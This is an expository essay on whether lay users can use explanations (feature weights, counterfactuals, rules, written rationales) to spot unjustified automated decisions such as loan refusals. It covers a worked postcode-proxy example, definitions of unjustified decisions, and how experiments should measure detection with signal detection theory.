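# Whether Lay Users Can Spot Unjustified Automated Decisions with the Help of Explanations

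## Automated decisions, explanations and what makes a decision unjustified

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or recommends to an official who usually follows the recommendation. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to filter job applications, and some schools use them to identify students who may have cheated in an exam. Officially, most of these systems only make recommendations, but Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that the resulting decisions are no less consequential for the people affected. The definition therefore covers systems that recommend as well as systems that decide.

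Most people these systems make decisions about are lay users, who have no training in machine learning and no professional knowledge of the field the decision concerns. An explanation is information about how the system reached a decision. Researchers in explainable AI, which develops methods for producing explanations, have long hoped that explanations would help people notice and object to decisions that lack good grounds. Researchers can test this in experiments only after defining what counts as good grounds.

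A lay person can be the subject of an automated decision, its reviewer or an outside observer. The subject is the person the decision concerns. She knows her own income and history, so she can catch a false entry that nobody else would, but she sees only her own case and wants a particular answer. The reviewer has to approve the decision before it takes effect. Human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop an automated system, depends heavily on reviewers, and a reviewer may be a clerk who knows little about lending and nothing about statistics. The outside observer has no part in the case. An experiment that shows participants a stranger's loan application puts them in this position, with no stake in the answer and no private knowledge of the facts.

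What a person can spot depends on their position, because some faults never show in a single case. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that the morally important properties of a scoring system are mostly patterns, such as how its errors fall on different groups, which emerge only once the system has scored many people. A reviewer with a thousand files might see such a pattern, but the subject of one decision can't see it from her own case, however good her explanation is.

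### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants like this:

Score = income in thousands + 2 × years in current job − 10 × missed payments − 15 for certain postcodes

The bank approves anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant has an income of 34, three years in her job, no missed payments and an address in one of the penalised postcodes. Her score is 34 + 6 − 0 − 15 = 25, so the bank refuses her. If she had the same finances but lived across the road, outside the penalised area, she would score 40 and get the loan.

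Suppose also that most residents of the penalised postcodes belong to one ethnic minority. Race is a protected feature, which means a decision may not lawfully be based on it. The postcode is then a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. The formula does not include race, so reading it will not reveal the link.

The applicant sees whatever explanation aid the bank provides, not the formula itself. An explanation aid is any tool that shows users explanations or justifications, or lets them question or challenge a decision. Six common types would each give her a rather different view of the same refusal.

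| Explanation aid | What the applicant would see | Does the postcode appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Income +34, years in job +6, missed payments 0, postcode −15 | Yes |
| Counterfactual | "With an income of 39 you would have got the loan." | No |
| Similar past case | "We also refused an applicant with an income of 36 and two years in the job." | Only if the bank shows the other applicant's address |
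| Rule | "We refuse applicants in your postcode who earn under 39 and have at most three years in the job." | Yes, in this version |
| What-if tool | A form in which she changes any entry and sees the new result | Only if she thinks of changing it |
| Written rationale | "Your income is too low for this loan. Our policy protects customers from debts they cannot carry." | No |

The counterfactual is true, because at an income of 39 the sum is 39 + 6 − 15 = 30, exactly the threshold. It is also useful to someone who wants a loan next year and can find a better-paid job. But it doesn't reveal that the bank took 15 points off for her address, and it makes the refusal look like an ordinary matter of income.

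A counterfactual explanation can omit a penalised postcode without anyone intending it to. The method looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would flip the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses a simple version for a demonstration. This version puts all features on a common scale, tries changes to one feature at a time and keeps the smallest change that works. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of 15, their years in the job have a standard deviation of 5, and one applicant in five lives in a penalised postcode, then that yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of 0.4. Five more units of income is a change of 0.33 standard deviations, two and a half more years in the job is 0.5, and moving out of the postcode is 2.5. The search returns income and leaves out the postcode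 because moving counts as a much larger change.

Feature-attribution methods divide the score among the features. The best-known, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and the model's average output among the features. In the standard calculation for a formula that adds up weighted features, like the bank's, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 30, four years in the job and half a missed payment, with one in five living in a penalised postcode as before. The average score is then 30 + 8 − 5 − 3 = 30. The refused applicant gets +4 for income, −2 for years in the job, +5 for her clean record and −12 for her postcode. Adding these shares to the average gives her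 score, 30 + 4 − 2 + 5 − 12 = 25.

So the postcode lowered her score by 15 points compared with an address elsewhere and by 12 compared with the average applicant. Both numbers are correct, but a lay reader who sees only one can hardly tell which comparison it reflects. Her income counts in her favour here, at +4, yet according to the counterfactual she needs a higher income. These statements don't conflict, since the first compares her with other applicants and the second with the threshold, but a reader would need patience to see why.

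LIME, another widely used attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each copy, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. On the bank's score it would recover the true weights, because the score is already a straight-line formula. Most modern models are not, so the fitted formula holds only for files close to the applicant's. As Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) explain in *Justifiability and AI*, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. LIME can therefore give the same features different weights for two people whom the same model refuses.

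Methods such as Anchors produce rules by searching for conditions under which the decision stays the same for nearly all similar files. An identical file from across the road is approved, so a rule with no exceptions would have to name this applicant's postcode. But a rule that needs to hold only 95% of the time can leave the postcode out if at least 95% of the similar files come from her area.

What an applicant learns from past cases depends on who picks them. The refused neighbour in the table suggests that the bank treats similar applicants the same way. An approved applicant from across the road, with an income of 33 and three years in the job, would score 39, and seeing that case would immediately lead the applicant to question the role of the postcode. Freiesleben and colleagues consider real contrasting cases like this a reasonable alternative to counterfactuals, though using them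 reduces other customers' privacy. The what-if tool lets the applicant choose which cases to test. She will find the postcode penalty in seconds if she already suspects one, but otherwise she may never find it.

Unlike all of these, the written rationale need not be connected to the formula. Somebody who knew only the outcome, the applicant's income and the bank's lending policy could have written it.

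### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A justification is an argument that a decision is right. It consists of a norm, which is a standard for good decisions that is independent of the system, and evidence that the norm supports this decision. In the loan example, the bank might justify refusing the applicant by arguing that it should lend only to people who are likely to repay, and that people with her finances seldom do. This argument doesn't describe how the system produced her score. The list of feature weights does, but it includes no claim that the weights are good ones.

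Babic and colleagues base their argument on an older distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act whether or not they moved anyone. A parent who asks a child to account for a broken window wants normative reasons, not a report of how the child picked up the stone and took aim. Likewise, an American appeals judge examines the reasons the trial judge gave in her opinion, not what may really have swayed her. On this view, tools such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide only an approximation fitted after the event. They don't provide normative reasons either, because fitting a formula doesn't show what is morally relevant. Babic and colleagues conclude that people subject to automated decisions have a claim to a justification and that an explanation is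 irrelevant. For example, a patient who is low on a kidney waiting list should be told about need, chances of success and expected survival.

Loi and colleagues reach a related conclusion about counterfactual explanations. These identify the features that mattered for one person and presuppose that the system should judge people by those features at all. An applicant who reads that an income of 39 would have been enough learns nothing about whether 39 is a sensible threshold.

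This seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't follow that explanations are dispensable, and one example in *Justifiability and AI* suggests that they are needed. The paper describes an organ-allocation formula that is fair and fully transparent except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Babic and colleagues use it to show that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it, since people who learned about the sports car rule would trust the formula less. But that loss of trust is deserved, and the explanation causes it. If patients were given only a well-written justification for their place in the queue, the rule might never come to light. The paper also mentions, as one view a society may hold, that race and religion should never enter into the calculation, whatever the consequences. Nobody can check whether a system respects that norm without some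 information about what went into the calculation.

Tajouri and colleagues distinguish explanation from justification slightly differently. An explanation describes what happened in the decision process, to help the affected person understand it. A justification gives reasons that she can find reasonable, so that she accepts the decision as legitimate. In their credit example, an applicant who is told that her income falls below the threshold may fairly ask who set the threshold and why. The justification consists of the lender's policy, the statistics behind it and the regulator's guidelines. Henin and Le Métayer hold that a justification must refer to an external legal or ethical norm, but Tajouri and colleagues think this isn't necessary and that what matters is the recipient's reasoned agreement.

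It is hard to study whether people can spot bad decisions without an external norm. If a justification succeeds whenever its audience accepts it, an audience that accepts a bad argument has made no mistake, and there is nothing to test. Tajouri and colleagues themselves describe a case that is difficult for this view. A company rejects all job applicants who live outside one affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires locally to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. Many applicants would find that reasonable, but the rule may still serve to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse districts. Only someone who compares the stated reason with the actual rule and its effects could notice this.

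The two camps disagree about whether the reason a system actually used still matters when someone can give a good reason for the same result. It doesn't matter for some faults, but for others the complaint is entirely about that reason, which is one reason to distinguish the kinds of fault.

### The kinds of unjustified decision

A decision is unjustified if the applicable norm and the facts of the case do not support it, or if it rests on a reason that the norm forbids. This definition covers four kinds of fault: an outcome that the norm does not support, false data, a forbidden or irrelevant reason, and an arbitrary choice between equally good models. Freiesleben and colleagues give the most exact account of three of these in a paper about contestability. They use the term to mean a person's ability to find evidence that should lead the decision-maker to reverse a decision.

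The definitions start from an outcome the decision-maker would like to know but can't observe, such as whether a bank's loan applicant will repay. The outcome y is 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. A *normatively correct* decision matches y, so the bank lends to those who will repay and refuses those who won't. The bank can't follow that policy directly because repayment lies in the future. Instead, it uses features x, such as income and payment history, and the probability p(x) that a person with those features repays. It also sets a threshold τ, which expresses how much risk of error it accepts. An *epistemically correct* decision is the one the features warrant, which is to approve if p(x) is greater than τ and refuse otherwise.

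The *actual* decision differs from this in two respects. The bank uses a model's estimate of the probability p because it doesn't know the true value, and it uses the features in its records, which may differ from the true features x. Either difference can make the decision wrong, and even an epistemically correct decision can fail to match y.

"Normative" here refers narrowly to the aims the decision-maker has actually adopted, whether or not they are morally good. Under this framework, the standard for judging the bank's refusals is therefore one the bank has already accepted. This is an advantage in a dispute, since most such disputes never reach a court.

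In the loan example, an unsupported outcome would be the refusal of an applicant whose finances, properly assessed, put her well within the risk the bank has agreed to take. False data is a separate fault. If the applicant lived across the road, her correct score would be 40. But if her file also contained two missed payments by another customer of the same name, she would score 20 and the bank would refuse her. The formula would have worked as designed, and an explanation that reported it faithfully would still let her spot the error if it showed the recorded missed payments, because she knows she never missed one. A reviewer or an outside observer would see an ordinary refusal of someone with a poor payment record.

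Arbitrary choice is a less familiar problem. Training a model involves many decisions, some as trivial as the number that seeds the random-number generator, and different decisions yield different models that predict equally well overall. A second scoring formula might give three points for each year in the job and subtract only 10 for the postcode. The applicant would then score 34 + 9 − 10 = 33 and get the loan. If both formulas predict past repayments equally well, the bank has no evidence for preferring the one that refuses her. Arbitrariness may sometimes be acceptable. Babic and colleagues allow that a random procedure might be a justifiable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, though not to allocate organs in normal times. But a model works poorly as a lottery, because once the bank has picked it, the same people lose every time they apply.

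The remaining cases are forbidden reasons, such as the postcode penalty, and irrelevant ones, such as the red sports car. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside protected features and proxies because research on fairness already discusses them at length. This omission matters because an account of unjustified decisions that covered only errors of prediction could miss decisions based on forbidden reasons. If people in the penalised postcodes really do repay less often, perhaps because of past discrimination, a refusal based partly on the postcode may be epistemically correct in their sense and still rest on a reason that the norm forbids.

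### Evidence against a decision

What could the applicant bring to the bank that ought to change its mind? Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence.

Incorrect feature values are the most straightforward reason a decision can be unjustified. If a loan applicant can prove that the missed payments on her file are somebody else's, and the model would have approved the corrected file, the bank has to reverse the refusal or question its own model. To make this case, she needs access to the data the bank holds on her and a what-if tool that shows whether the correction would change the decision.

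Predictive multiplicity is disagreement among equally good models about the same person. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 35 approve the applicant while 65 refuse her. If her features warrant approval, 65 models are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, 35 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, if the data are accurate, the chance of error is at least as large as the share of models in the minority. They recommend that banks report that share to each applicant. The figure applies to a model picked at random, and does not mean that this particular refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. Unanimity among the models is also weak evidence that a decision is right, because models trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

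Overruling evidence is information that the system never considered and that would change the decision if it did. If software flags a student for cheating, she can produce her drafts, handwritten notes and the file's version history. The loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, which the formula doesn't include. Freiesleben and colleagues show that an ideal predictor never makes more wrong decisions on average when it uses extra evidence, so the bank has a reason to consider the contract. But in practice the bank has no model that includes it, so the applicant must argue for its importance herself, and the outcome will depend on negotiation.

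This list does not include the usual kinds of explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and rules can reveal that a model errs somewhere near a person's case without showing that it errs about her. In one example, they trained a decision tree on part of a public set of 1,000 German credit records, then searched the refused applicants for the smallest change that would flip a refusal. One person had asked for 1,344 and would have got a loan by asking for 1,382. It makes no sense that borrowing 38 more should turn a bad risk into a good one, and most lay users would surely spot that. But this doesn't show which decision is wrong. The model may have been wrong to refuse 1,344, or the refusal may have been fine and it would be wrong to grant 1,382.

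The same point holds in a constructed example with numbers. Suppose a single feature x runs from 0 to 1, an applicant's true chance of repayment equals x, and the bank's threshold for approval is 0.5. The bank's model is faulty and approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 is refused and learns that a nearly identical applicant at 0.26 would have got the loan. She has found a real error, but the error is the other applicant's approval, and her own refusal is correct.

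The logic is sound, but the German example makes it look slightly more useful than it is. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let the tree overfit, and it classified 68% of the test cases correctly. A bank that approved everybody would be right slightly more often, since 700 of the 1,000 records are good risks. Odd reversals like the one at 1,382 should be rarer in a model that a competent lender would use, so a lay user who relies on spotting them will often find none. The refusal at 25 points is such a case, because everyone would expect more income to help, so the counterfactual gives no cause for alarm.

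The argument is also limited because it leaves ethical grounds aside. When the complaint is that the bank used a forbidden reason, using that reason is the fault, and a list of weights that includes "postcode −15" is direct evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the list reflects the model faithfully and whether the reader realises what a postcode can stand for. But Loi and colleagues warn that a counterfactual in which an applicant of another race receives a different answer can look like plain discrimination even when the designers included race to even out the system's error rates between groups. So a reader who sees that a system used a protected feature still needs a norm about how the system may use it to judge whether the decision was unjustified.

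### Two cases that test the definition

A decision can be unjustified even when its outcome is right. If the applicant with 25 points would have lost her job and defaulted, refusing her was normatively correct in the sense of Freiesleben and colleagues, because the refusal matches what would have happened. But the bank couldn't know she would lose her job, and she scored 40 and qualified on everything it did know apart from the postcode. The refusal was still unjustified because it depended on the postcode, a forbidden reason, and the bank had no good reason to refuse her at the time.

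The case is harder when the forbidden reason was present but made no difference. If her income is 20, she scores 20 + 6 − 15 = 11. Without the penalty she would score 26 and still be refused. The most natural reading is that this decision doesn't rest on the postcode, so the refusal stands, although the bank ought to repair its formula. Someone who thinks that using a forbidden reason makes every decision from that procedure unjustified will disagree. A participant who sees "postcode −15" beside this refusal and objects to it has therefore either made a mistake or found a fault, and the experimenters must decide which before they can mark the answer.

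The reverse case is a prediction that was reasonable but wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a loan applicant for whom all the evidence points to default, but who later wins the lottery and repays in full. Refusing her was normatively incorrect but epistemically correct. Under the definition, the refusal was justified, as long as "the facts of the case" means facts that somebody could have established at the time. Loi and colleagues defend the same verdict using John Rawls's idea of procedural justice. Any system that predicts human behaviour will sometimes refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid. If the system's goals are acceptable, its performance is good enough and the bank applies it consistently, its individual decisions are justified, including the wrong ones.

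Loi and colleagues take consistency very seriously, but a bank can accept overruling evidence and still be consistent. In their example, a hospital allots scarce life-saving treatment at random until the person in charge recognises the head physician's son and gives it to him. They argue that someone who accepts a system in general but asks for an exception in her own case is asking for something that would defeat the system's purpose if everyone received it. The applicant with the signed contract also asks the bank to depart from its formula, but she offers evidence about whether she will repay, which is what the formula is meant to estimate, and the bank can accept such evidence from anyone who has it. If it accepted contracts only from applicants on the right side of the road, the objection would apply to her request as well.

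## How a study tests whether people spot unjustified decisions

Suppose researchers want to find out whether a list of feature weights helps lay users catch unjustified loan refusals. They need a set of decisions, an answer key, one group of participants who see the weights and another who don't, a question for everyone, and a way to score the replies. A mistake in any of these can make the weights look helpful when they haven't improved anybody's judgement, or hide a real improvement.

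### From loan files to verdicts

The researchers might start with 40 refusals by a bank, half of them unjustified. Using only refusals matters because, if the justified decisions were all approvals, a participant could get a perfect score by objecting to every refusal out of sympathy. Any other consistent difference between the two halves, such as longer files or more unusual incomes in one of them, would create the same problem.

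Participants should then be randomly assigned to work with or without the aid, and both groups should judge the same 40 files. Having each participant judge 20 files with the weights and 20 without would take fewer people, but someone who has seen "postcode −15" in the first half will probably look for postcodes in the second. Her unaided score will then partly reflect what she learned from the aid.

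The wording of the question matters too. Participants asked "Is this decision justified?" judge the decision itself, while their answer to "Would you appeal?" also depends on how much trouble an appeal is. It helps to ask for a reason as well. Otherwise, a participant who objects to the postcode refusal because she thinks computers shouldn't decide about loans gets credit for catching a fault she never noticed. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, built a check of this kind into a word puzzle. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme and, if they thought it did, picked out the words that supported it. In a loan study, researchers could ask participants which line of the explanation was wrong.

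A hit is an unjustified decision that a participant marks as unjustified, and a false alarm is a justified decision that she marks as unjustified. The hit rate H is the share of unjustified decisions that are hits, and the false alarm rate F is the share of justified decisions that are false alarms. These two rates also account for the decisions she marks as justified, since someone who marks 70% of the unjustified decisions as unjustified has missed the other 30%.

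### Where the answer key comes from

The answer key, or ground truth, is the experimenters' answer to whether each decision was justified. Researchers can create this key in several ways, and each can go wrong.

The simplest method is to plant errors. For example, experimenters take an applicant who should score 40 and add another customer's two missed payments to her file, so that she scores 20 and the bank refuses her. Because they planted the error, they know exactly what is wrong. But if they add the same payments to the file of someone who would have scored 26, the bank refuses that person either way, and the error arguably hasn't made the refusal unjustified. Participants also need a way to notice the error. They can't know that the payments belong to someone else unless the file contains a clue, such as a different date of birth on the payment record. Without a clue, researchers can't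 learn anything about a participant from a miss. The unaltered files may also contain genuine faults, and if a participant finds one, researchers using the answer key will count it as a false alarm.

A deliberately biased model gives more realistic faults. Researchers build a penalty for some group into the system and let it decide every case. Many of its decisions would be the same without the penalty, though. In the loan example, removing the postcode penalty would reverse the refusal at 25 points but not the one at 11. So the researchers have to run each case again without the penalty to find the decisions it changed. Even then, they are assuming that the rest of the model is sound and that no other feature carries the same information as the postcode.

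A study can also judge decisions by recorded outcomes, which look more objective, and count a refusal as wrong if the person in fact repaid. But this marks a participant down for accepting a refusal that was reasonable at the time, such as that of the applicant who later won the lottery. Lenders also learn about repayment only from people they lent to, so the record contains nothing about most of the people they refused. Some data sets don't record repayment. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, trained a loan model on part of a public set of 614 home-loan applications, in which the labels show only whether the applicant got the loan. They did not use those labels as an answer key for participants. Doing so would have counted every past decision by the lender as correct, including any discriminatory ones.

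Researchers can also ask a panel of experts which decisions are unjustified. Experienced loan officers may disagree, and a majority vote hides how divided they were. They may also agree for bad reasons, since officers who have always marked down certain postcodes will see nothing odd in a system that does the same. Experts and participants may not have the same information. If the panel reads whole files and the participants read summaries, a participant can give a sensible verdict on what she saw and still be marked wrong. Extra knowledge can make participants look more capable than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on how well people check the output of AI models. It found that the checkers had information the models lacked, which probably contributed to the good results.

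Finally, the experimenters can state a norm, for example that the bank may not count an address against anybody, and mark every verdict by that rule. Participants then know what to look for, but the study tests whether they can apply a rule they have just been given, which is easier than recognising a bad reason unprompted. The choice of norm is also open to dispute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes this problem for the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, the company that provides a system tells its customers how accurate it should be, which gives a reviewer a standard for accuracy. But the reviewer must also protect fundamental rights, and in a hiring case it is unclear whether she must follow the provider's interpretation of fairness. According to the paper, the ground truth can drift in such tasks.

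For experiments with lay users, the best of these approaches is probably to plant faults that break a stated norm. The researchers then know what caused each fault and which standard it breaks, though the cases will be more clear-cut than real ones.

### Separating discernment from suspicion

Suppose participants in the loan study marked 50% of the unjustified refusals and 20% of the justified ones without the weights. With the weights, they marked 70% and 38%. The bank could truthfully announce that its explanations help customers catch 40% more unjustified refusals, while leaving out that false alarms almost doubled.

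Signal detection theory is a way to weigh these two changes together. It applies whenever people have to tell two states of the world apart on imperfect evidence (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). In the loan study, each refusal makes the participant somewhat suspicious. Unjustified refusals arouse more suspicion on average, but the amount varies randomly, so some justified refusals look worse than some unjustified ones. The participant objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion.

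In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of refusal, and the two curves have the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. It measures how well a person tells unjustified from justified decisions, apart from any general readiness to object. That general readiness is response bias. The number c measures it as the distance between her threshold and the point midway between the peaks. A positive c means she is reluctant to object and a negative c means she objects readily. The formulas are:

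d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Without the aid, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives d′ = 0.84 and c = 0.42. With the aid, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.38) is −0.31, which gives d′ = 0.83 and c = −0.11. The table adds a third, hypothetical result in which hits rise and false alarms stay the same.

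| Result | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct verdicts, 20 refusals of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 65% |
| With the aid | 70% | 38% | 0.83 | −0.11 | 66% |
| With an aid that improved discernment | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 75% |

The weights led participants to challenge more refusals but didn't make them better at telling unjustified refusals from justified ones. On average, participants caught four more of the 20 unjustified refusals and wrongly challenged 3.6 more of the justified ones. The share of their challenges that were correct fell from 71% to 65%.

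The extra suspicion may still benefit the bank's customers by making everyone object more, if a wrongful refusal does far more harm than an unnecessary review. But the bank could get the same effect without explaining anything, by telling people to object whenever they have any doubt.

A study that showed only unjustified refusals would have reported a rise from 50% to 70% correct, and its data could not have revealed the false alarms. Wixted calls testing people on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. The percentage of correct verdicts across both kinds is safer but can still mislead. In his example from memory research, one participant has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and another has 98% and 50%. The first gets 84% right overall and the second 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2, so they discriminate equally well. The second scores lower because they say yes more often.

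If a participant catches all 20 unjustified refusals, d′ can't be calculated directly, because z is undefined at a hit rate of 100%. A standard correction replaces 100% with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of unjustified cases, which here gives 97.5%. When many participants need the correction, Wixted thinks the procedure is at fault, perhaps because the task is too easy or has too few cases. If the two curves differ in spread, d′ calculated this way is only approximate. Researchers can avoid the threshold by showing two refusals side by side and asking which one is unjustified. The percentage correct is then a good measure of discernment. But a real reviewer sees one file at a time, and this test can't show how often she would object.

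Benk and Miller found a pattern like the one in the loan study among 290 UK participants, though their experiment tested judgement with an AI's help and did not ask anyone to catch bad decisions about people. A hit meant recognising a theme that the 16 words in a puzzle really contained. One group worked alone, and others got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with working alone, a bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so these participants accepted a theme on weaker evidence. The groups did not differ significantly in d′, but this finding is less firm than the change in c because each participant judged only 20 puzzles and the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Their c did not differ significantly from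 that of people working alone, though they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people given a bare recommendation.

### Oversight as a detection task

The same two quantities can describe the work of a human reviewer. Laws and guidelines demand that human oversight reliably reduce a system's risks. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that reliable error detection is crucial to this, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well she can detect errors, and her response bias is her tendency to report one, given the evidence she perceives.

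Measuring sensitivity separately from response bias distinguishes two kinds of bad reviewer who look alike in the bank's records because both let most unjustified refusals through. One can't tell unjustified refusals from justified ones and needs better information or training. The other can tell them apart but rarely says so, perhaps because every objection takes her an hour of paperwork. New explanations might do nothing for her, whereas less paperwork or different instructions could help immediately. Langer and colleagues sort such influences into features of the task, the system and the person. In the bank's case, the task includes the number of files per day, the system includes whether the screen shows the postcode penalty, and the person's features include knowing who lives in those postcodes. Any of these could affect sensitivity, response bias or both.

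Applying the theory to inaccurate outputs is straightforward, but for unfairness Langer and colleagues point out that someone must first choose a standard. That choice can change a participant's score even when her verdicts stay the same. Suppose 20 of the 40 refusals depended on the postcode penalty, and a participant objects to 16 of those and to 4 of the others. If the standard forbids penalising an address, and nothing else is wrong with the files, she has 80% hits and 20% false alarms, for a d′ of 1.68. Now suppose instead that a refusal is unjustified only if the applicant was a good risk. If half the applicants in each group of 20 were good risks, and her objections fall evenly on good and bad risks, she has 50% hits and 50% false alarms, for a d′ of zero.

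Applying the theory also requires defining what counts as a single item. Loi and colleagues point out that many faults appear only as patterns over thousands of decisions. The theory could still apply to these faults, but each item would have to be a whole batch of decisions that a reviewer accepts or rejects together.

### Why fairness ratings don't measure detection

Many studies of explanations and automated decisions measure perceived fairness (how fair participants say a decision or system is), trust, understanding or agreement, rather than asking for verdicts that could be right or wrong. The applicant who scored 25 might understand her refusal, trust the bank, agree with the decision and call it fair because she has read that an income of 39 would have been enough, yet still not notice the postcode penalty. A person who distrusts every automated decision and understands none of them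 will still object to a fair number of unjustified ones.

These measures can change even when the decisions stay the same. *Fairness, explainability and in-between (2022)* notes that explanations may raise perceived fairness regardless of how fair the system is. In its experiment with five styles of explanation, perceived fairness depended mainly on the system's outcome. If people call decisions unfair because they are refusals, they are showing a response bias.

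Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran one of the best-known studies of perception, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest insurance, froze a bank account or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight. Nineteen people discussed the cases in a laboratory. Online, 325 people each saw 12 cases with one of four styles of explanation or with none, and another 65 saw all four styles applied to the same person. Participants used five-point scales to rate statements about whether they understood the process, whether the factors were appropriate, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. In early tests, people had treated these statements as asking whether they agreed with the decision, so Binns and colleagues added a separate statement about agreement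 and put it first.

The style of explanation made little difference to people who saw only one style, but much more to those who could compare styles. Explanations that cited a similar past case tended to get the lowest ratings. In one example, the computer denied the cheapest premium to Sarah, who had driven for 17 years and had one accident that wasn't her fault. The explanation cited a similar customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year. One other driver's accident is weak evidence against Sarah, so participants who disliked this explanation may have been showing good judgement. But nobody had established whether Sarah deserved the cheapest premium. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves rather than taking them from a working model, so participants could not be right or wrong about a system's actual reasons.

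Schoeffer and colleagues did use a working model. They collected 397 usable responses about applicants it had rejected, and varied how much participants learned. One group learned only that the company had refused the loan. A second also saw the factors in the decision, a third saw the factors and their order of importance, and a fourth saw both plus three counterfactuals. Across the four groups, the average rating for informational fairness, roughly whether people feel they have adequate information about a decision, rose from 2.71 to 2.93, 3.30 and 3.68 out of 5. Trustworthiness rose from 3.01 to 3.10, 3.43 and 3.51.

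With the least information, 79% of participants felt they lacked what they needed to judge whether the procedure was fair, while with the most, only 22% asked for more. So people were more likely to feel able to judge when they had more information, but the study didn't test whether they could. Schoeffer and colleagues say they didn't need to quantify how fair the system was because they weren't asking participants to assess that. Yet their model did use gender, though as the least important factor, and one participant wrote that using gender at all seemed unfair and that they couldn't tell how much it had mattered. That looks very much like someone spotting a forbidden reason, but the study had no way to score it.

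In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues had 267 participants each read one of 24 versions of a story in which a bank rejects a loan application from a person named Kim. The study left out gender and marital status because the law protects them. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, whether and how Kim could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Explanations clearly raised perceived informational fairness, and a right to contest raised perceived procedural fairness, which concerns how the bank reached the decision. The study found no sign that human oversight affected perceived procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one.

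These results don't show whether the explanations made participants better judges. A higher rating is welcome if Kim's rejection was justified, but if it wasn't, the explanation made the bank's unjustified decision more acceptable to participants. Each participant also judged only one rejection, so there was no justified case to compare with an unjustified one. These are not failings, because the research set out to measure perceptions.

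Rating scales could still show whether people spot unjustified decisions if half the cases were unjustified and the researchers knew which. The researchers could then compare ratings of the justified and unjustified cases. An aid that raised both sets of ratings equally would have made people more lenient, while one that widened the gap between them would have made people more discerning. People's agreement with the statement that Binns and colleagues used would serve as a verdict in the same way.

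### Warnings and placebo explanations

What participants expect before they see the first file can change the result as much as the aid does. People who assume that a bank's computer is usually right will rarely object, and a warning that some refusals are unjustified will make them object more. In the loan study, unaided participants had a d′ of 0.84 and a c of 0.42. If a warning moved their threshold to the midpoint and did nothing else, they would mark 66% of the unjustified refusals and 34% of the justified ones, close to the 70% and 38% that the aid produced. So if researchers warn only the group that sees the feature weights that the system makes mistakes, they can't know whether the weights or the warning caused the difference.

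The content of the warning matters as well. Someone who knows that exactly half the refusals are unjustified can aim for 20 objections. Wixted describes how such instructions shift the criterion in either direction in memory experiments. Recchia and colleagues used vaguer wording, and the evaluators in both of their studies knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This is closer to the position of a real reviewer, for whom bad decisions are usually the exception. A warning might also improve sensitivity if it made people read more carefully, so a thorough study would give it to half of each group, in identical wording.

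The control group poses a similar problem. Participants who get an explanation have more to read than those who get none, and they may treat the bank as more open just because it has written something. A placebo explanation is a text of about the same length and tone that contains no information about the decision, such as "Our system carefully assessed your application against our lending criteria and found that it did not qualify." If the placebo changes hits and false alarms just as the feature weights do, the content of the weights can't be what mattered. Since the placebo gives no hint about which refusals are unjustified, any rise in d′ from it must have another cause, such as slower reading.

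It is hard to write a neutral placebo text. Its official tone may reassure some readers, while others may notice that it explains nothing and become more suspicious, so a study with a placebo group should also have a group with no explanation. None of the experiments by Binns, Schoeffer, Yurrita and their colleagues included a placebo group. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the length and format of their explanations may have affected the ratings. In the study by Schoeffer and colleagues, only the group with the least information did not learn that the decision was automated, so part of any difference between that group and the others could come from how people feel about computers deciding on loans.

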